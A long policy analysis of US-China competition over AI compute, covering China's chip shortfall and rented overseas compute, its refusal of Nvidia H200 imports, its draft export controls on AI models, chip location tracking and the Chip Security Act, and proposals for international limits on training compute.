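China can put pressure on Washington by retaliating, but for computing power it is relying largely on Huawei, which designs the Ascend series of AI chips. China's plans to build up its chip industry are decades old, but the controls made them far more urgent. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that American restrictions had pushed Beijing to seek self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain. The current Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve it.

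Chinese-designed chips took 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those sales, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan cites. Nvidia alone held at least 90 per cent before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and its rival Cambricon planned to make 500,000 chips. These figures show growth in production, but market share is a poor measure of quality when the government is keeping the main competitor out.

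Huawei's individual chips remain well behind American ones. It compensates by wiring many chips together into clusters such as the CloudMatrix 384 and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. The clusters perform strongly but use more electricity for the same work than comparable American systems. Huawei said in September 2026 that it had put more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 clusters into operation. It also brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by nine months to early 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

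China's bigger problem is making enough chips. ASML cannot sell China its most advanced lithography machines, so Chinese factories must print the finest circuits in several passes with older ones. Each extra pass adds cost and ruins more chips. China is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI, an American research group, considers this shortage an even more important obstacle. It estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will supply less than 4 per cent as much computing power as those Nvidia ships worldwide. A Chinese laboratory has built a prototype of the advanced lithography machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

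### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have partly made up for the controls by training models in South-East Asia. They trained more of their models there after Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their most advanced language models on Nvidia chips in data centres there that non-Chinese companies owned and ran, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии*. DeepSeek was an exception. It trained its models in China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the bans, and worked with Huawei on the next generation of Chinese chips.

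Analysts measure China's AI compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s (the H200's predecessor) that would match its combined peak speed. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, put the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them accessed remotely. Its forecast for the end of 2027, made before the new rule, was 8.8 million, including 2.8 million accessed remotely. About 65 per cent of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips.

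All these numbers are rough. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated a total of 2.8 million but expressed confidence only in the order of magnitude, mainly because smuggling and remote access are hard to observe. ChinaTalk then estimated that remote access supplied more than a third of China's compute. By November it had lowered this to about a fifth, close to the Institute for Progress's figure.

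Rented chips matter more than their one-fifth share suggests because they tend to come in large clusters. They make up a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Losing them could quickly delay new models. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was due in November and may slip into 2027. Lin also cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas compute.

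Even with rented chips, China has far less compute than the United States. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Efficient methods partly explain why they are so close, as does distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies accuse several Chinese laboratories of doing this without permission.

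### Turning down the H20 and H200

Despite this shortage, Beijing has mostly resisted the chips that Washington was willing to sell. After the Trump administration agreed in July 2025 to license the H20, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the chip's security, and around August Beijing effectively halted sales. In the following months it barred government-funded data centres and Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025).

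In December 2025, Trump approved exports to China of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. Chinese officials held emergency meetings in response. One proposal would have required companies to buy a set ratio of domestic chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In mid-January, customs officers told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. A person briefed on the instructions called them "basically a ban for now", according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). By then, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each.

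Later in January, Beijing reportedly agreed to import several hundred thousand Nvidia H200 chips, but the buyers pulled back after new government guidance. By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but no chips had arrived, according to ARY News' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). After meeting Xi that month, Trump said China "chose not to" approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval* reported.

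In July Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training. Beijing was by then stricter than Washington, since its total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000, while the American licences allowed for about 750,000. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. In early November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At January's price they would be worth about $16 billion.

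Most of the details come from anonymous sources, and the relevant Chinese ministries declined to comment or did not reply. But American officials have said on the record that Beijing was blocking the sales, and the stockpile in Hong Kong is hard to explain any other way.

### Access or independence?

In January, people who spoke to Reuters couldn't say whether Beijing meant to keep the H200 out, protect its own chipmakers or gain leverage over Washington. Its later decisions best fit the aim of protecting its chipmakers. In July it allowed the H200 for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, the work of running finished models. It let in only some of the 600,000 H200s, which suggests that it wasn't simply seeking more compute or immediate independence from foreign chips.

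Security probably matters too. The H200s pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, and Chinese officials reportedly worry that someone could tamper with them there, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. That worry could justify keeping the chips out of government systems, but it doesn't explain very well why ByteDance would be allowed to use 10,000 of them and not 75,000. The leverage theory is harder to test, because Beijing may have stated its demands in private.

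Chinese AI companies want access to American chips. Besides their H200 orders, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow. By late October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. In response to the remote-access rule, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu fell by more than 6 per cent at their lowest on 17 November, while those of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9 per cent.

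Renting chips in Malaysia gives Chinese laboratories access to the Blackwell chips that Washington won't sell to China, and it leaves the domestic market to Huawei. This may be why Beijing objects so strongly to losing rented chips while it turns away chips for sale. No Chinese official has given this explanation, and the arrangement may have developed without anyone planning it.

The refusals weaken Beijing's argument about development. Beijing can still say that Washington denies it the best chips, but for much of 2026 China's own government kept hospitals and factories from benefiting from the H200. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says Beijing's priority is to end the country's dependence on American technology within two to three years. That would require Huawei to grow extraordinarily fast.

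## Why does China restrict exports of its own AI?

Beijing protects Chinese chipmakers by restricting Nvidia's chips. It is also preparing to control what Chinese AI companies export. On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine.

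The public could comment until 15 November. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the additions as a proposal on 3 December, and the ministries appear not to have issued a final list. The announcement also required companies, with immediate effect, to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

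### From TikTok to Manus

China first published the catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. Many entries have little to do with high technology. In 2020 the ministries removed techniques for making caffeine and vitamin B2 and rewrote an entry on silkworms, according to the official text of that year's changes.

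The 2020 revision also added algorithms, including "personalised information push", according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. Such software picks the next video for each viewer on TikTok, ByteDance's video app, and is arguably the app's most valuable part. The first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American assets to an American company, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The new entry let Beijing block such a sale.

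Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools), had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. MOFCOM reviewed the deal, the NDRC then led a security review, and the companies had to reverse the purchase, according to ChinaTalk (2026).

According to ChinaTalk, the October announcement turns that decision into a general rule. A company must now register before a foreign owner takes control of listed technology in China, and it would need an export licence once the catalogue is final. Moving to Singapore first would not avoid these requirements, since taking the technology there would itself be an export. A company that left before the rules existed, as Manus did, could still argue that its technology was no longer in China. It is also unclear how the rules apply to minority investments, according to National Law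 Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

Companies can also transfer know-how through their staff. The State Council's 2026 regulations on outbound investment forbid companies to transfer prohibited technology by posting engineers abroad, giving technical guidance or training foreign staff, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's newsletter *中伦e简报* (2026). Companies need a licence to transfer restricted technology in any of these ways.

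The first signs of the draft catalogue came in July 2026. The Financial Times reported that MOFCOM was consulting companies about controls on AI models, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). The talks included Alibaba and ByteDance and covered foreigners' downloads of model weights (a model's trained parameters) and ways to stop Western companies from buying leading start-ups, according to Capacity's *China considers export controls on AI*. Reuters could not verify the story, according to Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*. The week before the story appeared, Xi had been offering developing countries wider access to Chinese AI.

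The report now looks largely right. In answers to journalists in October, printed by the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026), MOFCOM said it had listened to the main companies before publishing the draft. But the draft was much less strict on downloads than the July reports suggested.

### What the draft would prohibit or restrict

The ministries propose to prohibit six of the AI technologies and restrict the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) goes through the entries. Those on the prohibited list include:

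- AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to escape detection, if it meets set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems;
- high-performance agents used in such sensitive systems;
- certain systems for checking whether media are genuine, when they serve to manage risks from China's cross-border data transfers;
- large models that companies offer as services after training them on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law.

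The restricted list is more varied. It includes tools that find software vulnerabilities, agents that plan tasks and work together, some designs for AI and memory chips, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. It also includes voiceprint recognition, translation between Chinese and minority languages, and highly accurate deepfake detectors. Most of these entries apply only above a stated level of performance.

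Two restricted entries cover large models. One applies to models trained on "important data", which China's internet regulator broadly defines as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model is exempt from this entry if the important data was legally available to the public. It is also exempt if the developer took the necessary security measures and the important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, did not substantially improve research capability in the field's core technologies, and does not reappear in the model's output. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent would be 15 billion tokens.

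The other entry covers the "core technology" of advanced models. That means the weights, key checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), source code, architecture and techniques for faster training or operation. A model counts as advanced if it meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

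Published accounts disagree on how the two entries fit together. ChinaTalk, which quotes the text of Announcement 48, and Akin both treat the three tests as sufficient by themselves. Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that a model exempt under the important-data entry can still fall under the other one. The Straits Times, which seems to have merged the two entries, reported that a model would have to be trained on important data and also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Under that reading, a developer could avoid the control by leaving sensitive data out.

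### How much the three tests would catch

No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites.

The parameter test matters more because of how Chinese laboratories save compute. Many of them build "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small part of the network for each token, so training compute depends on the number of active parameters rather than the total. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for example, easily passes the parameter test with 2.4 trillion parameters, but its name indicates that only about 95 billion are active at a time. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

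ChinaTalk counted only four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters. But several laboratories had models above or near 1 trillion, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion. A developer could also keep a model just under the limit, since developers choose how many parameters a model has.

The top-ten test is the vaguest. A note to the draft refers to rankings by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, but doesn't name any. Models can qualify on overall performance, specialised abilities, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or "others". Rankings often disagree, and a small, cheap model could qualify just by being popular. This could happen often, because Chinese models are widely used. In mid-2026 they handled about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, an American service that directs users' requests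 to different models, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*.

### What counts as an export

MOFCOM's export restrictions apply only when restricted technology leaves China. Foreign customers who use a restricted model through an app, website or API receive its answers but not the model itself, so MOFCOM does not count this as an export. MOFCOM also exempts lightweight versions that run on a phone or laptop, though it has not said how light they must be.

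Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export, even if the Chinese company keeps the intellectual property and runs the servers itself. MOFCOM promises "automatic licensing" for lower-risk cases such as a company's own overseas cloud, and also for joint research that uses foreign resources, for having chips made abroad and for work on international standards. In most cases, companies could export as soon as they filed the paperwork. Akin notes that MOFCOM has not yet released all the details.

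The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. Releasing a new model's weights for the first time still requires a licence, though MOFCOM lists open release among the exports that qualify for an automatic one. The government would therefore learn of each major open release before the public did, and it could later stop making the licences automatic.

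Since 16 October, China has required companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) can add other cases by notice. Companies must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The requirement also covers exports that were already under way on 16 October. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a system in earlier revisions of the list and thinks Beijing is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

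Registration has not been much of an obstacle so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered, then completed open releases and overseas licensing within six days of the announcement, according to a state broadcaster's social media account quoted in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media had an obvious interest in publicising smooth cases, but these two still suggest that registration can be quick.

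### Kimi K3 and an unreleased successor

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its 2.8 trillion parameters made it the world's largest open model at the time, according to People's Daily Online's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). K3 therefore meets the parameter test, but its weights are public. Suppose that Moonshot also has an unreleased successor with 3 trillion parameters, trained without core or important data. The draft would apply to the two models as follows.

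| What Moonshot does | Kimi K3 | Unreleased successor |
|---|---|---|
| Offers online access from China | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Installs the model in its own cloud abroad | Published weights not controlled | Export; automatic licence available |
| Installs it in a foreign company's cloud | Published weights not controlled | Export; ordinary licence probably necessary |
| Sells ownership to a foreign company | Licence for any unpublished core technology | Licence necessary |
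| Publishes the weights | Already done | Export; automatic licence available |

A sale of K3 is complicated because, even after publishing the model's weights, Moonshot would still have unpublished training code and perhaps earlier checkpoints. These are core technology under the draft, and a foreign buyer would probably want them more than the weights, which it can download for free.

Until the final catalogue takes effect, Moonshot would only need to register a sale of the successor, unless an existing entry covered it. The government could still block the deal on other grounds, as it did with Manus.

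If Moonshot had trained the successor on core data, the model would be on the prohibited list and no licence would be available. Even online access might then be unlawful, because MOFCOM's exclusion for online services applies only to restricted models.

Moonshot has already released one successor, publishing the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro shortly before 21 November, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态* (2026). The article praises the release and does not mention registration. The draft rules have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing their largest models.

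### Safety, know-how or leverage?

MOFCOM says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It warns that terrorists or other malicious groups could use technologies such as automated malicious code against critical infrastructure, and that this would threaten "the shared security of humanity", in the words of Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. (MOFCOM's own term for such groups is "non-state actors".)

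That explains some entries well. The ministries propose to prohibit the export of malicious code that rewrites itself, which is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Software that finds vulnerabilities can help defenders as well as attackers, so it makes sense to require a licence.

The rules on large models are much harder to explain this way. If Beijing were mainly worried about misuse, open releases would concern it most, because anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model without supervision. But an open release qualifies for an automatic licence, and a sale to one identifiable foreign company does not. The top-ten test also fits this explanation poorly, since a model could be controlled for being among the ten safest in the world. And MOFCOM says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, a criterion that reflects competitive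 value more than danger.

Protecting know-how explains these features better. A laboratory can publish its weights and still keep its training methods and engineers, but it may lose both if it sells itself to Meta. The same motive fits the controls on chip designs and on solar manufacturing, where China leads the world. China added battery technology to the catalogue in 2025. The introduction to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, interprets this as a sign of confidence in Chinese leadership.

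Chinese leaders may not see protecting know-how and protecting national security as separate reasons to restrict exports. ChinaTalk sorts the AI entries into those that mainly protect intellectual property and those that mainly protect the state, but it also quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. This is similar to Sullivan's view that leadership in computing is itself a security interest.

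Some commentators think China restricts these exports to gain leverage. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, says China is building bargaining power to match American control of hardware. Chinese researchers have also proposed a method for choosing which technologies to withhold from the United States and its allies, according to The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026). One of the researchers stressed that the method was an academic exercise and that the government had not adopted it.

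Restricting exports of AI models would give China little leverage at present. American manufacturers cannot quickly replace Chinese gallium, but a company that lost access to future Chinese models could keep running the ones it had downloaded, or pay more for an American one. Beijing would gain much leverage only if Chinese laboratories overtook American ones and stopped publishing their models' weights. The draft would give Beijing the legal means to use that leverage, and some officials may support the draft for that reason alone.

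China could also offer access to its AI as a reward. Its commerce ministry promises "more convenience and support" for certain technology exports among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

### American controls on models

The United States has tried twice to control exports of AI models themselves. The first attempt, the Biden administration's abandoned diffusion rule, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for closed models. That figure comes from a 2023 American executive order, and ChinaTalk notes that California uses it too. MOFCOM says it consulted international practice when drafting its list.

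Chinese officials had access to the text of the American AI diffusion rule. CCID, a Chinese state think tank, published a partial translation, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), six days after the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal. CCID said it hoped to help the relevant Chinese departments, and the translation is on the Ministry of Commerce's website.

The Chinese draft has much in common with the American rule. Both exempt published weights because nobody can recall them. But the Chinese draft would control more than weights, and it adds the parameter and top-ten tests. The American rule had an adjustable threshold, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). In the Chinese draft, the top-ten test adjusts automatically as models improve, while the other two tests stay fixed until the ministries revise them.

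The second American attempt, on 12 June 2026, went much further. The Commerce Department sent a letter to the American AI company Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This requirement covered online access, which China's draft does not restrict. The letter was never published by the department. Two weeks later, the department exempted some "trusted partners", and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, according to Mondaq. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions for longer. The restrictions have since ended, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

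China's procedure compares well with that episode. MOFCOM published a draft, explained it and gave companies a month to comment. However, it imposed the registration requirement without notice.

### Does China copy what it condemns?

Beijing accuses Washington of stretching the concept of national security to restrict ordinary trade, and a critic could fairly say the same of the draft. On security grounds, the draft would require a licence for a popular chatbot model because it ranks in a top ten. The ministries also cite national security for their controls on solar cells.

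MOFCOM replies that the revision is routine and not aimed at any country. It says the scope is "precise and limited", that companies can still export most AI technology freely, and that the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* quotes Chinese analysts who say companies can still export restricted technologies if they comply with the rules.

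Being open to licensing is a weak defence, because BIS also licenses chip exports and Beijing has never accepted that as an answer to its complaints. The description of the controls as "limited" is only partly convincing, because the top-ten test could cover many models and MOFCOM would decide which rankings count.

China's claim to treat all countries alike is stronger. American chip rules single out China and other listed countries, while the Chinese catalogue applies to exports to every country. The promised help for WAICO members would weaken this claim, since joining a body that China founded would make it easier to obtain Chinese technology.

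China also has a better answer on jurisdiction. The draft regulates transfers out of China and has no apparent equivalent of the suspended rare earth rule on foreign-made goods, so a Brazilian company that lawfully obtained a Chinese model would not need MOFCOM's permission to pass it to a customer in Chile. BIS claims authority over similar re-exports of American chips.

The practical effects differ even more. A hospital in Nairobi could still use the best Chinese models online, or download them once their developers published the weights, whereas a Chinese laboratory cannot lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips and now faces limits on renting them.

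## Would China accept international limits on compute?

China does not appear to have said publicly whether it would accept an international limit on compute. Such a limit would require governments to accept a common rule and let others check that they were following it, whereas the US restrictions on chips and the restrictions China is preparing on models are unilateral.

Chinese officials often talk about computing power, but they have not said whether China would accept international limits on it. People use the term "compute governance" for at least four policies, and China's view of one is weak evidence of its view of another.

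| Policy | Who controls it | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Planning data centres at home | Each government | Practises it |
| Giving developing countries more compute | Donors, companies and international bodies | Supports it |
| Tracking exported chips | The exporting country | Objects when the United States does it |
| Verified limits on AI training | The members of a treaty | No known public position |

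### More compute, at home and abroad

The Chinese government plans data centres much as it plans power stations. Under its "East Data, West Computing" programme, which the NDRC and three other agencies launched in full in February 2022, eight regions serve as national computing hubs. Land and electricity are cheaper in provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu than on the coast, so companies can send work there that doesn't need an instant response. In October 2023 six government departments set a target of more than 300 exaFLOPS (3 × 10²⁰ operations a second) of total national computing power by 2025, and China has set no upper limit.

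Beijing also wants more compute abroad. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for faster data centre construction and help for developing countries, which is also part of WAICO's work. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese contacts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 as willing to invest in such infrastructure alongside the United States.

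A country could support all this and still accept a limit on the largest training runs. Planning would make a limit easier to carry out, since a government that approves its large data centres already knows where they are. But neither policy commits China to a limit.

### How a chip could reveal its location

Satellite navigation is a poor way for exporters to track smuggled chips. The signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, and a smuggler can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

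The leading alternative measures delay. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a valid reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 750 kilometres away, because light travels about 1,500 kilometres in that time, there and back. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip cannot be there. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, since a congested network also causes delay.

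Engineers have demonstrated location verification on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The method is vulnerable because someone with physical access might extract the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself. Putting that key in a machine in Malaysia would make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by its physical peculiarities instead. They re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips, but only in small tests.

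Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip was computing or let anyone turn the chip off. Much of the argument between China and the United States comes from treating these separate functions as one.

### The Chip Security Act

The original text of the Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Licence holders would have to report any credible sign that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with. The department could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user.

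Besides addressing chip location, the original bill required the department to study "workload verification" (checking what a chip is doing) and ways to modify how illegally acquired chips function.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. It did not require companies to install tracking technology or remote shutdown, and it let existing business practices count as security measures, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Exporters might comply through on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The office expected BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff.

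The bill cannot be read as *requiring* a kill switch or geofencing (a limit on where a chip will work), according to the text quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. Supporters insist that the bill contains no kill switch, and the fund says that it explicitly forbids one. But the quoted text would not stop a company from adding either feature voluntarily, and a reader in Beijing would notice that.

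By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress had not yet passed. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the latest version would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

Nvidia belonged to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November it said that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia's tracking software estimates a chip's position from its operating data and network delays (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). A Chinese laboratory that rents from a neocloud in Malaysia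 may therefore soon be using tracked chips, even if Congress does not require tracking.

### Why China summoned Nvidia

China's clearest reaction to chip tracking came on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. The Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and submit documents, according to *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips* (Tang, 2025). A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal protections.

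Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice in which the Cyberspace Administration gave two reasons for its suspicion: American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. The agency offered no technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and that nobody could access or control them remotely.

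A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the most obvious fine was only 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The commercial damage was greater. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August Chinese authorities had sent a range of companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government or national security work.

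The Cyberspace Administration did not clearly distinguish between locating a chip and disabling it. Still, the regulator's concern had some basis, because Congress was then considering a bill that ordered a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips. Some American specialists share part of that concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the plan with the Clipper chip, a failed 1990s encryption device, promoted by the Clinton administration, that had a built-in backdoor for officials.

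The summons also suited Chinese chipmakers. Ten days earlier, the Ministry of State Security had warned of backdoors in foreign hardware and suggested domestic chips for sensitive posts. A real security fear and industrial policy both supported the decision, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

China objects to chip tracking because an American company would hold the data and the American government could obtain it. It does not object to tracing goods in general, as its suspended rare earth rules show. A tracker that Chinese engineers could inspect, and that reported to a body that included China, would meet much of China's objection, though no Chinese ministry has proposed one.

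### What a treaty would ask of China

The most detailed plan for such a body comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group. MIRI considers human extinction a likely result of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

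The draft sets two limits on training:

- above 10²⁴ FLOP, members would prohibit new training runs;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and monitoring.

These limits are so low that a developer with 15 trillion tokens of text could train a model of only about 11 billion parameters before reaching the upper one. DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025, used about four times as much compute as that limit allows, and the largest Chinese training runs by October 2026 had used about twenty times as much. China's draft export catalogue also sets a threshold in FLOP, but it is a hundred times higher, and exceeding it triggers a requirement for an export licence, not a ban on training.

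To enforce the limits, members would have to find the chips. Governments would combine company reports, sales records, electricity use and intelligence, and could demand inspections at short notice. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the upper limit, so a small hidden cluster would be little use for training a large model, although the same 16 chips could pass the lower limit in under three weeks.

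A complete register would cover about 3.6 million H100-equivalents in China, if the Institute for Progress's estimate is right. It would reveal smuggled chips, Huawei's true output, and any chips the armed forces use. According to Scher and colleagues, remote methods aren't reliable enough yet, so inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

The draft would also have members forbid some research on AI algorithms, because better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year, which would steadily weaken a fixed limit. Members would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. China would have to let foreigners verify what thousands of its scientists were working on, unless the parties agreed to rely on intelligence and whistleblowers instead.

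China would gain substantially from accepting a limit on training, which would stop the United States from using its great advantage in compute to train ever larger models. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead. China and the United States would be the founding members of the executive council that runs the agreement, so Washington could not change the rules alone.

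Other terms would be awkward for Beijing. A council of two great powers is hard to reconcile with its insistence that the United Nations be at the centre of AI governance. Members would also withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that didn't join, so China would be denying developing countries technology it says they have a right to. Anyone who pursued superintelligence anyway would face sanctions and possibly stronger measures.

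Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University describes a more gradual route in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). It would start with national rules, which a new international agency would then harmonise and monitor. A separate chip agreement would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record it in a register, with random audits added later. Only countries with certified rules could import the best chips.

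That incentive would have been strong in 2022, but it is weaker now that Beijing is turning away H200s. It might still work for the newest American chips, which Chinese laboratories badly want. But China would be joining an arrangement designed by its rivals, since Belfield builds it on existing American export controls, has the United States and its allies run the largest training projects, and leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase.

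Beijing also has reason to be wary of compute thresholds because they could become part of export controls. Chatham House recommends that the United States and its partners add thresholds to their controls, arguing that several layers would be harder for adversaries to evade than one. The same threshold could serve as a shared safety limit in a treaty or as another American restriction, depending on which countries had to comply.

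### No official answer

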